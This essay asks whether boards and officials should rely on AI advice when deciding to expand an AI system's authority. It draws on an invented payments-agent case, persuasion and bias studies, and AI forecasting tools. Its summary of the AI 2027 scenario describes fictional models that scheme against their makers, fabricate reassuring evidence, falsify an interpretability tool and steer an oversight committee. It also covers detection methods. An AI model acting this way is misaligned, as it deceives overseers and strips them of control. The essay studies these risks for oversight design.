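# Should people use AI when deciding whether to give AI more power?

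## What is being decided, and the ways to keep AI out or let it in

An expansion of authority is a decision that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system do more, reach more, or act with less human approval than before. For example, a company might let a program answer customers without a clerk reading the reply first, or a legislature might allow driverless cars onto a new class of road. The people who make such decisions increasingly use AI to summarise papers, grade tests and draft recommendations, so the system being judged, or a closely related one, may influence the decision. Some safeguards would keep AI out of all or part of the process. The case against them is that these decisions may be too hard to make well without AI.

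*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) uses "authority" to mean the decision rights that an organisation attaches to a system's outputs and the expectation that people will comply with them. An organisation can extend both without changing the system's technical abilities.

### The payments agent

In this invented example, a food wholesaler has used an AI agent for six months to read its invoices, match them to orders and draft the payments. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can carry out a series of actions as well as write text. A clerk approves every draft before the company pays. The finance director now proposes letting the agent send payments of up to £20,000 to suppliers already on file without anyone's approval, within a daily cap. The board must approve or reject the proposal.

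Real firms are close to this point. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants still used agents mainly for recommendations, while technology firms and payment systems were working to automate the final step. She thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes "AI wallets", which hold money in advance and let an agent spend it up to a cap without anyone approving each transaction. The board's vote would also set the agent's remit, which affects who is legally responsible for its actions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that a principal normally answers for an agent only while the agent stays within its remit. An agent that goes beyond its remit becomes responsible itself, a rule that has traditionally depended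 on the agent being a legal person, such as a human or a company.

AI could enter the board's decision at four points, beginning with the test results. The finance team ran the agent on 18,000 past invoices, some of them doctored, with no clerk involved, and a second model graded the results and marked 72 payments as wrong. The finance director then wrote the briefing paper with an AI assistant, possibly one built on the same model as the agent. The night before the meeting, a director or two will ask a chatbot to summarise the paper and will use its answer in the discussion. This last habit is common. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a 2026 survey of 104 directors of US public companies, in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months and roughly 30% had used it to summarise board papers.

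The remaining option is to give AI a vote. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026) reports a survey of 777 Norwegian board members. Three in four used AI in board work, but across every group, boards did not want AI as a decision-maker. By contrast, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI, a neural network, has a seat on its board of directors and the right to vote.

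However it decides, the wholesaler's board can go wrong in two directions. A false approval grants authority that the board should have withheld: the agent goes live and pays a forger who has copied a supplier's letterhead. A false refusal withholds authority that the board should have granted: clerks go on approving thousands of drafts that were right all along. Suppose that approval saves £120,000 if the agent is sound and loses £2 million if it has a weakness that fraudsters can exploit. With p as the probability of such a weakness, approval pays only when

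(1 − p) × 120,000 > p × 2,000,000,

which puts p below about 5.7%. Everyone on the board may agree that the agent is good at its job. The vote turns on whether the chance of a rare and expensive flaw is nearer 3% or 10%, and few directors could work that out from their own reading of a long paper.

The two sums also involve value judgments, since somebody has to decide how much weight to give the clerks' jobs, or a small supplier who goes unpaid for a month. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies, calls it "values laundering" when an AI system appears to resolve such trade-offs and hides the choice by seeming neutral.

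### How AI advice can mislead a board

Steered advice is advice slanted toward one outcome, whether by training, by someone's design or by the AI's own aims. In the payments case, every sentence in the assistant's summary is true, but it opens with the 99.6% of trial payments that were right and leaves the forged invoice that got through for an appendix. This kind of selective presentation is central to the essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Its scenarios include foreign states that plant secret loyalties in a model during training, and models that seek power for themselves. A more ordinary cause would be commercial, since the agent's vendor may also sell the assistant.

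Steering is hard to recognise because good advice also changes minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats telling beneficial influence from harmful influence as a central challenge. The wholesaler's board would face this problem on a small scale, because a summary that leaves out most of the trial may be slanted or may just be well edited.

Anchoring is the pull that a first answer exerts on later judgments, even when people mean to judge afresh. A director who reads "ready for release" at the top of the board paper starts out inclined to approve and has to find reasons not to. *First Impressions* (2026) applies the term to shoppers who see an AI summary before the customer reviews, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applies it to pathologists who make their own estimate and then see a program's. An honest summary can also anchor its readers, so a board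 still has this problem even when it has every reason to trust its assistant.

Consulting a second model is a less useful check when the two models have correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges or models make on the same cases. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. For example, suppose two models each miss one forged invoice in five. If their misses are independent, 4% of forgeries get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the same forgeries fool both, 20% get past, and the second model adds confidence without catching any more forgeries. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) discusses a related worry called algorithmic monoculture, in which many people who rely on one algorithm may do worse collectively even where it makes each of them more accurate. According to the paper, how far this applies to AI advice depends on measurable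 conditions, such as how few companies supply the models and how similar the models' answers are.

### Four arrangements

Under full AI assistance, members use AI at every stage. They may have it search all 18,000 trial payments, argue against the proposal or redraft the resolution. This is very attractive because directors otherwise see mostly what management shows them. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* says such tools let directors analyse the material independently and find risks they would otherwise miss. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a similar use in government, in which courts and Congress get expertise at low cost by questioning an AI system about an agency's decision. Anthropic's release reviews already come close to full assistance, since Claude, the company's AI model, checks the evidence about Claude.

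Full assistance risks turning consultation into delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison or reduced thought. Directors who ask the assistant how invoice fraud works are consulting it. If they pass the resolution because the assistant's summary favoured it, they are delegating, even though they voted. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on earlier research to make the same point, that a person can keep formal authority after their judgment has weakened.

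In an AI-free review, members may not use AI while reading, discussing or deciding. The wholesaler's directors would get the paper and the test records but no chatbot. This would keep their own AI assistants from steering them, but they would have no chance of going through 18,000 payments before the meeting.

A parallel unassisted committee is a second group, added alongside the AI-assisted board, that judges the same proposal separately and without AI. At the wholesaler, it might consist of three retired finance managers and an auditor. Neither group would see the other's verdict until both had written theirs down. They would also need a rule for disagreements. Requiring both groups to approve makes false approvals rarer, while accepting approval from either makes false refusals rarer.

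A board can also consult several independent advisers, such as two models from different companies, a fraud investigator and an outside accountant. Each works from the raw records without seeing the others' opinions, so one biased adviser has less influence. This depends on the advisers making different mistakes, which using separate advisers doesn't guarantee. The accountant, for example, may have run the records through one of the same two models.

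### Four depths of insulation

Insulation is any measure that keeps some or all AI influence out of a deliberation. An AI-free review and a parallel unassisted committee both depend on it. In practice, "without AI" can mean very different things.

The shallowest rule is to keep AI out of the meeting room. The chair collects phones and laptops, and the directors talk and vote unaided. One person can enforce this for an afternoon. But directors do their reading at home, where they meet background AI use, which is AI influence nobody chose at the time, such as search summaries or briefing papers drafted with AI. A director who looks up invoice fraud may well find an AI-written answer above the links. Cai (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, which supply such answers, had 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also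 describes workplace software that may show a recommendation before users have formed a view, and writing assistants that make unsolicited suggestions. Companies may have little idea how much of this goes on. *How boards are using AI today*, which Cooper and Morrison (2026) wrote for Deloitte, reports a survey in which most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all.

Barring AI-written briefs is harder, because the rule has to bind people outside the board, such as the finance director, her staff and the vendor's engineers. The board also can't check compliance by reading the finished brief. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracks the use of em dashes in nearly 150,000 press releases from the US Congress. Their use shifted broadly in 2025, but em dashes can't show who wrote any single release, since some people like them and some users of AI take them out.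 In government, the rule would also interfere with the use of tools that officials already have. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes one such program, Redbox, which was used to summarise policy submissions and had more than 1,000 users across two UK departments.

A board that wants no AI-processed evidence must do without any model that selected, scored or summarized the test records, though it still needs the agent's own payments, since those are what is being tested. A diligent person can write a briefing paper by hand, but grading by hand may be too expensive for the company. At three minutes each, the 18,000 trial payments take 900 hours. A random sample of 600 takes 30 hours, but would miss a flaw that affects one payment in 500 about 30% of the time. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that grade other AI systems, says models are used for this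 work because human grading is slow and costly and human graders disagree. Developers also use model-written grades as reward signals in training, so an AI judge may have shaped some of the agent's habits however carefully the wholesaler runs its own tests. Public bodies face the same difficulty with other kinds of evidence. Consult, another of the UK tools that the Institute for Government lists, sorts responses to public consultations, and the government says it does this a thousand times faster than human analysts.

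The most far-reaching rule would exclude board members who formed their views with AI. A company can pay to redo a brief or a test, but it cannot restore the opinions a director would have held without AI, or find out what they were. Part of the difficulty is that directors read AI-assisted text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates from shifts in word frequency that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by the end of 2025. That estimate does not cover writing about payments, and using AI to write a text does not mean that AI formed the opinions in it, but a director who reads widely has almost certainly read some AI-assisted text.

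A strict rule that counted work experience would also shut out many of the people who have seen AI agents fail. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work but can CFOs trust it*, 79% of chief financial officers said that AI agents handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload, and 86% said that their teams had encountered inaccurate or invented data. The board would need an AI-free human baseline for this depth of insulation, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether one still exists.

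### The dilemma

Insulating the decision from AI to any degree means giving up some of its help, which is worth more the more capable the AI is. A more capable AI can also do more harm if its help is slanted. A weak assistant biased toward approval will miss the one forged invoice among thousands, but its arguments are clumsy enough for directors to see through. A strong assistant can find the invoice, and can also present the file so that nobody else notices the forgery.

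Let s be the chance that the advice is steered, b the gain from honest advice and h the loss from steered advice, both measured against deciding alone. Listening is better on average when (1 − s) × b > s × h, or equivalently when s is below b/(b + h). If a better model doubles both b and h, the threshold stays the same, though more is at stake. If h grows faster than b because directors can no longer check the work, the threshold falls, and the board should ask for stronger assurance that the better model's advice is honest.

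People may well do the opposite. In the main scenario of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a politician facing a hard decision relies on AI, which has proved the most capable adviser. The essay predicts that people who distrust AI too much to rely on it will lose ground to those who do rely on it.

A fair objection is that boards have always depended on experts who know more than they do and have interests of their own. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno respond that people can contest a human adviser's reasoning and hold the adviser responsible, while a language model's reasoning is opaque and it carries no professional liability. An auditor who hides a forged invoice, for example, can lose her licence. The board also needs a basis for its estimate of s, and a model's assurance that its advice is honest can't provide one, because it would read the same whether or not it was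 true.

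## Experiments on slanted AI advice and how far it moves people

### The argument for keeping AI out

People who want to keep AI out of these decisions often point to how developers train models. A developer can make a model more persuasive by showing people its answers and asking whether they feel convinced. Training it to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations, which costs more and may not work where the experts disagree. On questions that nobody can easily check, training may therefore produce a model that is better at convincing people than at answering correctly. Whether to give an AI system more authority is often such a question, since the answer may not be clear for years.

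A related worry is that companies and states are racing to build and deploy AI, while deciding what AI should do takes slow thought and argument. If the systems that win the race also advise on that decision, the result may depend on who won. One proposal is therefore to keep the deliberation separate from the race.

Neither point is enough to justify excluding AI from the decision, because a board could listen to a slanted adviser and discount its advice. The argument for exclusion also depends on people being bad at recognising slanted advice, and it is much stronger if the advice is most likely to be slanted when the AI least deserves more authority.

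The wholesaler's payments agent shows why the timing of the slant matters. Suppose the board starts with a 10% chance that the agent has a weakness fraudsters can exploit. An independent adviser recommends approval for 95% of sound agents and 20% of flawed ones. After its recommendation to approve, the chance of a weakness is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%,

which is well below the 5.7% at which approval stops paying. Now suppose that the board's assistant runs on the same model as the agent, and that whatever makes the agent unsafe also makes the assistant vouch for it. The assistant recommends approval 95% of the time either way, so the chance stays at 10% and the board should refuse. A board that knew this could ignore the recommendation and lose nothing. The harm comes when it mistakes the assistant for an independent adviser, and approves a 10% risk that it believes to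 be 2.3%.

### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI development might go, illustrates this argument. According to a leaked memo, Agent-4, the newest model from an invented American company called OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. The company and the government set up a joint Oversight Committee, and worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario has a separate ending for each possible outcome.

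In the ending where the committee keeps Agent-4 running, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 can tell from the company's internal messages what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make it more trusting. It prevents the damaging evidence from appearing and supplies the reassuring kind. For example, it builds a tool for reading a model's internal reasoning that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy. Soon cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress consult it for hours a day, and its advice arguably plays down the case for anything against its interests.

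Meeting without AI would have done little to help this committee. Human researchers and executives argued both sides before the 6–4 vote. The later grant of autonomy rested on test results that Agent-5 had arranged, and the members would still have seen that false evidence without their AI assistants. They would have needed evidence that no untrusted AI had touched, but by then OpenBrain's staff could barely follow the research. Persuading the committee in the scenario also didn't take superhuman eloquence, because it had decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and the rival was close behind.

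In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and AI-assisted checking catches Agent-4. Researchers isolate copies of the model saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies provides more evidence. OpenBrain then builds more transparent models. Once one of them, Safer-3, gives better advice than people do, OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most decisions and the President consults it on geopolitics. Committee members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so no member can secretly get help against the others. Even so, AIs write most of the safety case and tests for the next model, and the human team can't be sure what it has missed.

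So the scenario supports distrusting AI advice more clearly than banning it. It shows how slanted advice could lead to a disastrous expansion of authority, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

### Do models favour AI?

Models seem to rate AI highly as a field. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It first gave them 100 requests for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what company to start. None of the requests mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. The share ranged from 41% of the investment lists to nearly all of those about study and start-ups. This alone doesn't establish bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and the prompts asked for the current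 "top" or "most promising" options, which favours fashionable answers.

The same researchers compared models' estimates with official records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries for the AI jobs by 11.0% and for the others by 3.5%. In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers swapped the job titles and kept every other detail the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the real AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. Models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes award, by 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes (95% interval: 13% to 46%). All 11 models leaned toward AI in both comparisons.

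A bias of this size would matter more in some parts of the wholesaler's decision than in others. If the assistant overstated the agent's expected savings by 10%, at £132,000 instead of £120,000, the break-even chance of a weakness would rise from 5.7% to 6.2%, which would rarely change the vote. But if it estimated the chance of a weakness at 5% when the evidence pointed to 10%, the board would approve when it should refuse. Trabelsi and colleagues did not measure whether models understate risk in this way. They also gave the models no search tools and switched off or minimised their step-by-step reasoning, so a director's assistant might do better.

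Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, came closer to the board's question of whether to rely on a machine or a person for a particular task. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. They then showed the models ten past predictions by each, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better one in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on each equally often. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly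 more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm.

Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models from the same three developers. These models picked the stronger predictor more accurately, and the remaining lean toward algorithms in their bets was of borderline statistical significance. Their stated trust, however, had shifted toward algorithms, from clearly favouring humans to near neutral, and they favoured the algorithm more often than before. A board therefore shouldn't treat an assistant's account of its own leanings as a test of them, or assume that a result from one generation of models holds for the next.

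AI-written briefing papers raise another problem, because models tend to choose AI-written prose over human prose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between items, one described by a person and the other by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed their data, which cover 109 products, 100 research abstracts and 250 films. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between each of these and a human-written one, seeing every pair in both orders. The models chose the AI-written product descriptions between 26 and 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. They chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

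Żatuchin wanted to know whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The re-analysis models the share of trials in which model *j* chose a text by model *i* as

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ[i = j] + e(i, j).

Here μ is the overall average, a(i) is how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every model, b(j) is how strongly chooser *j* leans toward AI text in general, and e(i, j) is noise. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own text. Across the three sets of items, γ was estimated at 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five points, so it is unlikely that models strongly prefer their own text here, though a small preference is possible. If the finance director drafts the board paper with one company's assistant and a director summarises it with another company's, using different vendors may do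 little to remove the advantage of AI prose.

The result may not hold for every kind of text. Żatuchin applied the same method to an earlier experiment, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a model's own passage also repeats what the model would have said anyway, so the models may have favoured agreement rather than style. That possibility should worry a board whose assistant grades the trial and then summarises the results.

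AI can also shift the stance of a person's own writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested models that were told to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller models, shifted the posts' stance significantly on every topic, toward "in favour" on all of them except atheism. The opinion a model gave when asked directly accounted for only about 17% of the variation in these shifts (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models gave positive opinions but edited the posts in the opposite direction. So the finance director could write her own recommendation, ask an assistant to tidy the English, and present the board with a firmer case than she meant to make. Asking the assistant beforehand for its opinion of payment agents would give her only a rough idea of how it might slant her text.

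These are fairly mild leanings in ordinary models, and training data full of enthusiasm for AI could explain much of the pattern. They support the claim that AI advice can be slanted toward AI, but they don't address the more alarming claim that an untrustworthy system would slant its advice the most. To test that, researchers would have to compare models that deserve more authority with models that don't, and see which argue harder for it.

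### How far a conversation moves people

The largest experiments on persuasion come from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three of them in Britain, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, then rated the statements again. The model was instructed to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so it measures movement toward the assigned position whether or not that position was right.

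The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that model size was not the main source of persuasive power. Extra training could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. A board therefore has less reason to feel safe using a small model, which may be poor at finding a forged invoice among 18,000 payments but still good at arguing for approval if somebody has trained it to do that.

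The London School of Economics' *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with facts were the most convincing. In the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the researchers counted the claims a model made under each set of instructions and compared the counts with participants' final opinions. They assigned the instructions at random, so the comparison does not simply reflect which participants happened to draw out more facts. But it can't fully isolate the effect of the facts, because telling a model to give more information may change other things about a conversation.

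In checks of 466,769 claims, the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. The wholesaler's directors are used to trusting a paper that is dense with figures, and that density is what persuaded people in the trials. But they also have the payment records, so somebody can look up whether a figure is right. This would catch false claims in the summary but not an omission, such as that of the forged invoice, which was left to an appendix.

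*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial in *Nature* in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Few of them can have changed sides over a shift of that size, but it is large for such a short conversation on a subject that most of them had heard about for months.

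The effect of a four-point shift on a committee's vote depends on where its members start. In a hypothetical committee of ten, each member rates a proposal from 0 to 100 and votes for it if the rating is above 50. If every rating is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and advice raises each one by 3.9 points, each member has about a 4% chance of switching from no to yes. The chance that at least one member switches is 1 − 0.961¹⁰, or about 33%. One changed vote usually makes no difference to the result, but it would turn a 6–4 refusal into a tie. The same advice would change more votes on a committee of undecided members, because more of their ratings would lie just below 50.

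These experiments are only a rough guide to how a real board would respond. Directors know much less about payment agents than voters know about presidential candidates, which may make them easier to sway. But directors also talk to one another, can call witnesses, and may lose their seats over a bad decision, all of which could make them more careful than people who chat with a model for an online study. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade, whereas most assistants are instructed to help. The trials therefore measure how far a chatbot steered toward one side can move an ordinary person in a short time, but not how often a board would encounter one.

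### Whether people notice, and whether a warning helps

The argument for exclusion is strongest if directors cannot discount slanted advice even when they know it may be slanted. None of the studies cited here tested whether they can. In the political trials, the methods that made conversations less accurate also, on average, made them more persuasive. This is indirect evidence that people are poor at discounting such advice, since participants who were good at spotting doubtful claims should have been persuaded less when a model made more of them. But these participants had little reason to check the claims, and a director with an auditor on call is in a better position to do so.

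People become warier as an AI's role grows. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for various tasks. People chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation and 38% of the time when the AI would act on their behalf. This caution is sensible for someone choosing a personal assistant, but it leaves a board exposed to slanted advice from an AI it only consults. The wholesaler's directors might debate at length whether the agent should pay invoices alone, and never ask whether they should rely on the assistant that summarised the papers for that debate.

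The same study suggests how a steered adviser could get people to listen. Its advisers discussed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Participants chose to ask this adviser in 40% of cases, more often than they chose the one that matched both their values and their likely decision. They may have wanted a fresh view from somebody who understood them, which is a good reason to seek advice, and choosing an adviser doesn't mean following its advice. Still, a director who cares about the clerks' jobs may listen longest to an assistant that argues automation would be good for the clerks.

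A warning could also do harm if it led directors to discount an AI's honest warnings as much as its slanted reassurance. A useful warning would have to specify which claims to doubt. For instance, a board might accept an assistant's list of failed payments, which it can check, but give no weight to the assistant's opinion that the failures are minor.

### Human advisers slant their advice too

One argument is that AI should be treated like other interested parties, with disclosure, cross-examination and a hearing for the other side. Lobbyists and consultants also have something to sell, and nobody proposes keeping them out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative argument. A rule against slanted advice would cover most sales presentations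 and many expert reports.

The reply works less well when one system advises everybody. Rival lobbyists have reasons to expose each other's omissions, and a legislator can usually find out who pays them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-5 advise Congress, the cabinet and the armed forces at once, all with the same hidden aim, so an official who seeks a second opinion from another office gets the same advice. A board that uses AI advice should therefore care about who else relies on the same model, as well as how slanted it is.

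A better objection to excluding AI is that people are biased too. In the earlier study that Bo and colleagues used as a template, people favoured human experts over algorithms in 77% of tasks. In other experiments, people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed the human alternative. The wholesaler's directors will see 72 wrong payments in the trial report but may never see how many errors the clerks made over the same period. Without AI advice, they could reject a sound agent for that reason alone. An honest assistant could request the clerks' error rate and correct the comparison. Its forecasts may also be useful.

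AI could also correct a director's false belief, but the political trials did not distinguish such corrections from other changes of mind. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether advice helped, and decisions about AI authority rarely have them.

None of the studies cited here observed officials or directors deciding whether to give a real AI system more authority while taking advice from that system or a closely related one, which would be the most direct test of whether to exclude AI from such decisions. Researchers could approximate this with past cases whose outcomes they know, such as payment agents that later proved sound or failed. They could randomly assign experienced board members to decide with an honest assistant, a slanted one or none, warn half of those with an assistant, and count the false approvals and false refusals in each group. However, the researchers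 would have to build the slanted assistant themselves, and an AI slanting its advice for its own ends might be harder to catch than anything they knew how to build.

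## Forecasting with AI help, and the case for using it

### Why Forethought wants more AI advice

Keeping AI out of a decision protects a board from steered advice, but the board may then overlook a danger that an honest assistant would have pointed out. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt stress the harm that AI help could prevent. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the paper for people who work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of these risks today, and also as a source of tools for dealing with them.

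Their argument begins with the claim that people handle a new problem better if they see it coming and have some idea what to do about it. Fast progress leaves less time to anticipate problems and work out responses. Good AI assistants could help people understand a changing situation quickly enough to prevent catastrophic decisions.

The order in which new abilities arrive also matters. If models that can forge convincing invoices appear in March and tools that detect the forgeries appear in June, businesses are exposed for three months. Developing the detection tools four months sooner would remove the gap. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore think that even small speed-ups could be crucial. They expect companies to build the most profitable tools soon anyway, but extra effort to bring some others forward by many months or even years. One group can usually build a helpful tool on its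 own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. They suggest that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be working on speeding up helpful tools.

This argument supports building the tools, but somebody could accept all of it and still keep an assistant out of a vote on its own authority. Even so, the point about speed applies strongly to decisions to expand an AI's authority. By the time a committee working without AI has read the trial records of the wholesaler's payments agent, the vendor may have replaced the model inside it.

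### Two proposed tools

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes what such tools might look like. One is "ambient superforecasting". Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the tool would make forecasts of that quality as easy to get as search results.

A director might type, "Is the payments agent safe?" The tool would first turn this into questions with definite answers, such as "Will the agent send more than £5,000 to a fraudster by 30 June?" A model trained for forecasting would then look for similar past cases, search for other relevant information, possibly including the company's own records, and estimate a probability for each question. Finally, the tool would explain the estimates and how the precise questions differ from what the director had in mind. It might also warn her if its record on such questions was weak.

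Even the choice of question can bias a forecast. A £5,000 threshold misses a hundred small losses, and a June deadline misses a weakness that fraudsters take a year to find. The design lets the user help choose between versions of the question, but this protects the board only if somebody notices what each version leaves out.

The other tool is "scenario planning on tap". The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system picks out the people and forces that matter. Models play the people, as in a role-playing game, while another model acts as "game master" and decides what their choices lead to. The system runs the story hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which events affected the result.

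For the wholesaler, the players might be a fraudster, a clerk, a supplier and a bank. Suppose the fraudster gets away with money in 40 of 500 runs, usually after the agent accepts a change to a supplier's bank details. The board shouldn't read this as an 8% chance of fraud, since the figure depends on the game master's judgement, and Forethought warns that systematic biases there would distort everything that follows. Knowing how the fraud usually succeeds is more useful, because the company can telephone suppliers before accepting any change to their bank details. That is probably worth doing whether the true chance of fraud is 2% or 8%.

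Forethought calls these tools "double-edged swords". People could use them to plan schemes that benefit themselves and harm everyone else. If better forecasts require ever more computing power, the rich could buy the best ones and use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. Users could also trust the tools too much and make worse decisions. Forethought proposes distributing the tools widely, so that many people have similar analyses and are harder to mislead, and publishing where the tools perform well and badly. Its best guess is that the benefits outweigh the harms, but it considers this a judgement to revisit.

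Those dangers come mainly from the people who use the tools, but a board also has to worry about the tool itself, because its maker may profit if the proposal passes. An overview of the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, suggests tests that would let people compare AI systems for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such tests would help a board more than distributing the tools widely, because directors, auditors and regulators who all consulted the same slanted tool would agree with one another.

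Even with an honest tool, people could lose the benefits of thinking through the future themselves. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning argued that much of the exercise's value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If a computer generates the options, they may lose the skill of imagining others. Harford (2026) makes a similar point in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, comparing automated forecasting to having a model write one's essay. The wholesaler's directors could avoid some of this loss by writing down their own scenarios before they run the tool.

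### How to score a forecast

Whether AI improves judgement is easier to test in forecasting than in most other fields, because the answers eventually arrive. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

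Suppose a director forecasts whether each of three other wholesalers will pay a forged invoice this year. She says 10%, 20% and 70%, and only the third firm pays. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and her Brier score is their average, about 0.047. Somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A colleague who says 0% for all three scores 0.333, because he was certain the third firm wouldn't pay and it did.

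On average, exaggerating makes a forecaster's score worse. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The second term reflects luck, which no forecaster can remove. Because of it, a good forecaster can easily lose to a bad one over three questions, so short records are unreliable.

### A trial with a good assistant and a bad one

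In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, they asked online participants six questions that would be settled by the end of the year, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, how many commercial flights would operate on December 31, and how many AI papers would appear on a large preprint server. The final sample was 991 people.

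The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, told to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (the frequencies of similar past events). The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

The answers were quantities rather than probabilities, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth and rescaled the errors to make the questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the bad one (28% lower). The difference between these two stronger assistants could easily be due to chance.

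The bad assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of migrants, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% too high for the good assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through the numbers may have helped people even when the numbers were wrong. But the result depended heavily on one question, about the bitcoin network's computing rate, that many participants seem to have misunderstood. The bad assistant's users gave much higher answers to it, which happened to be closer to the truth. When the researchers dropped this question, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

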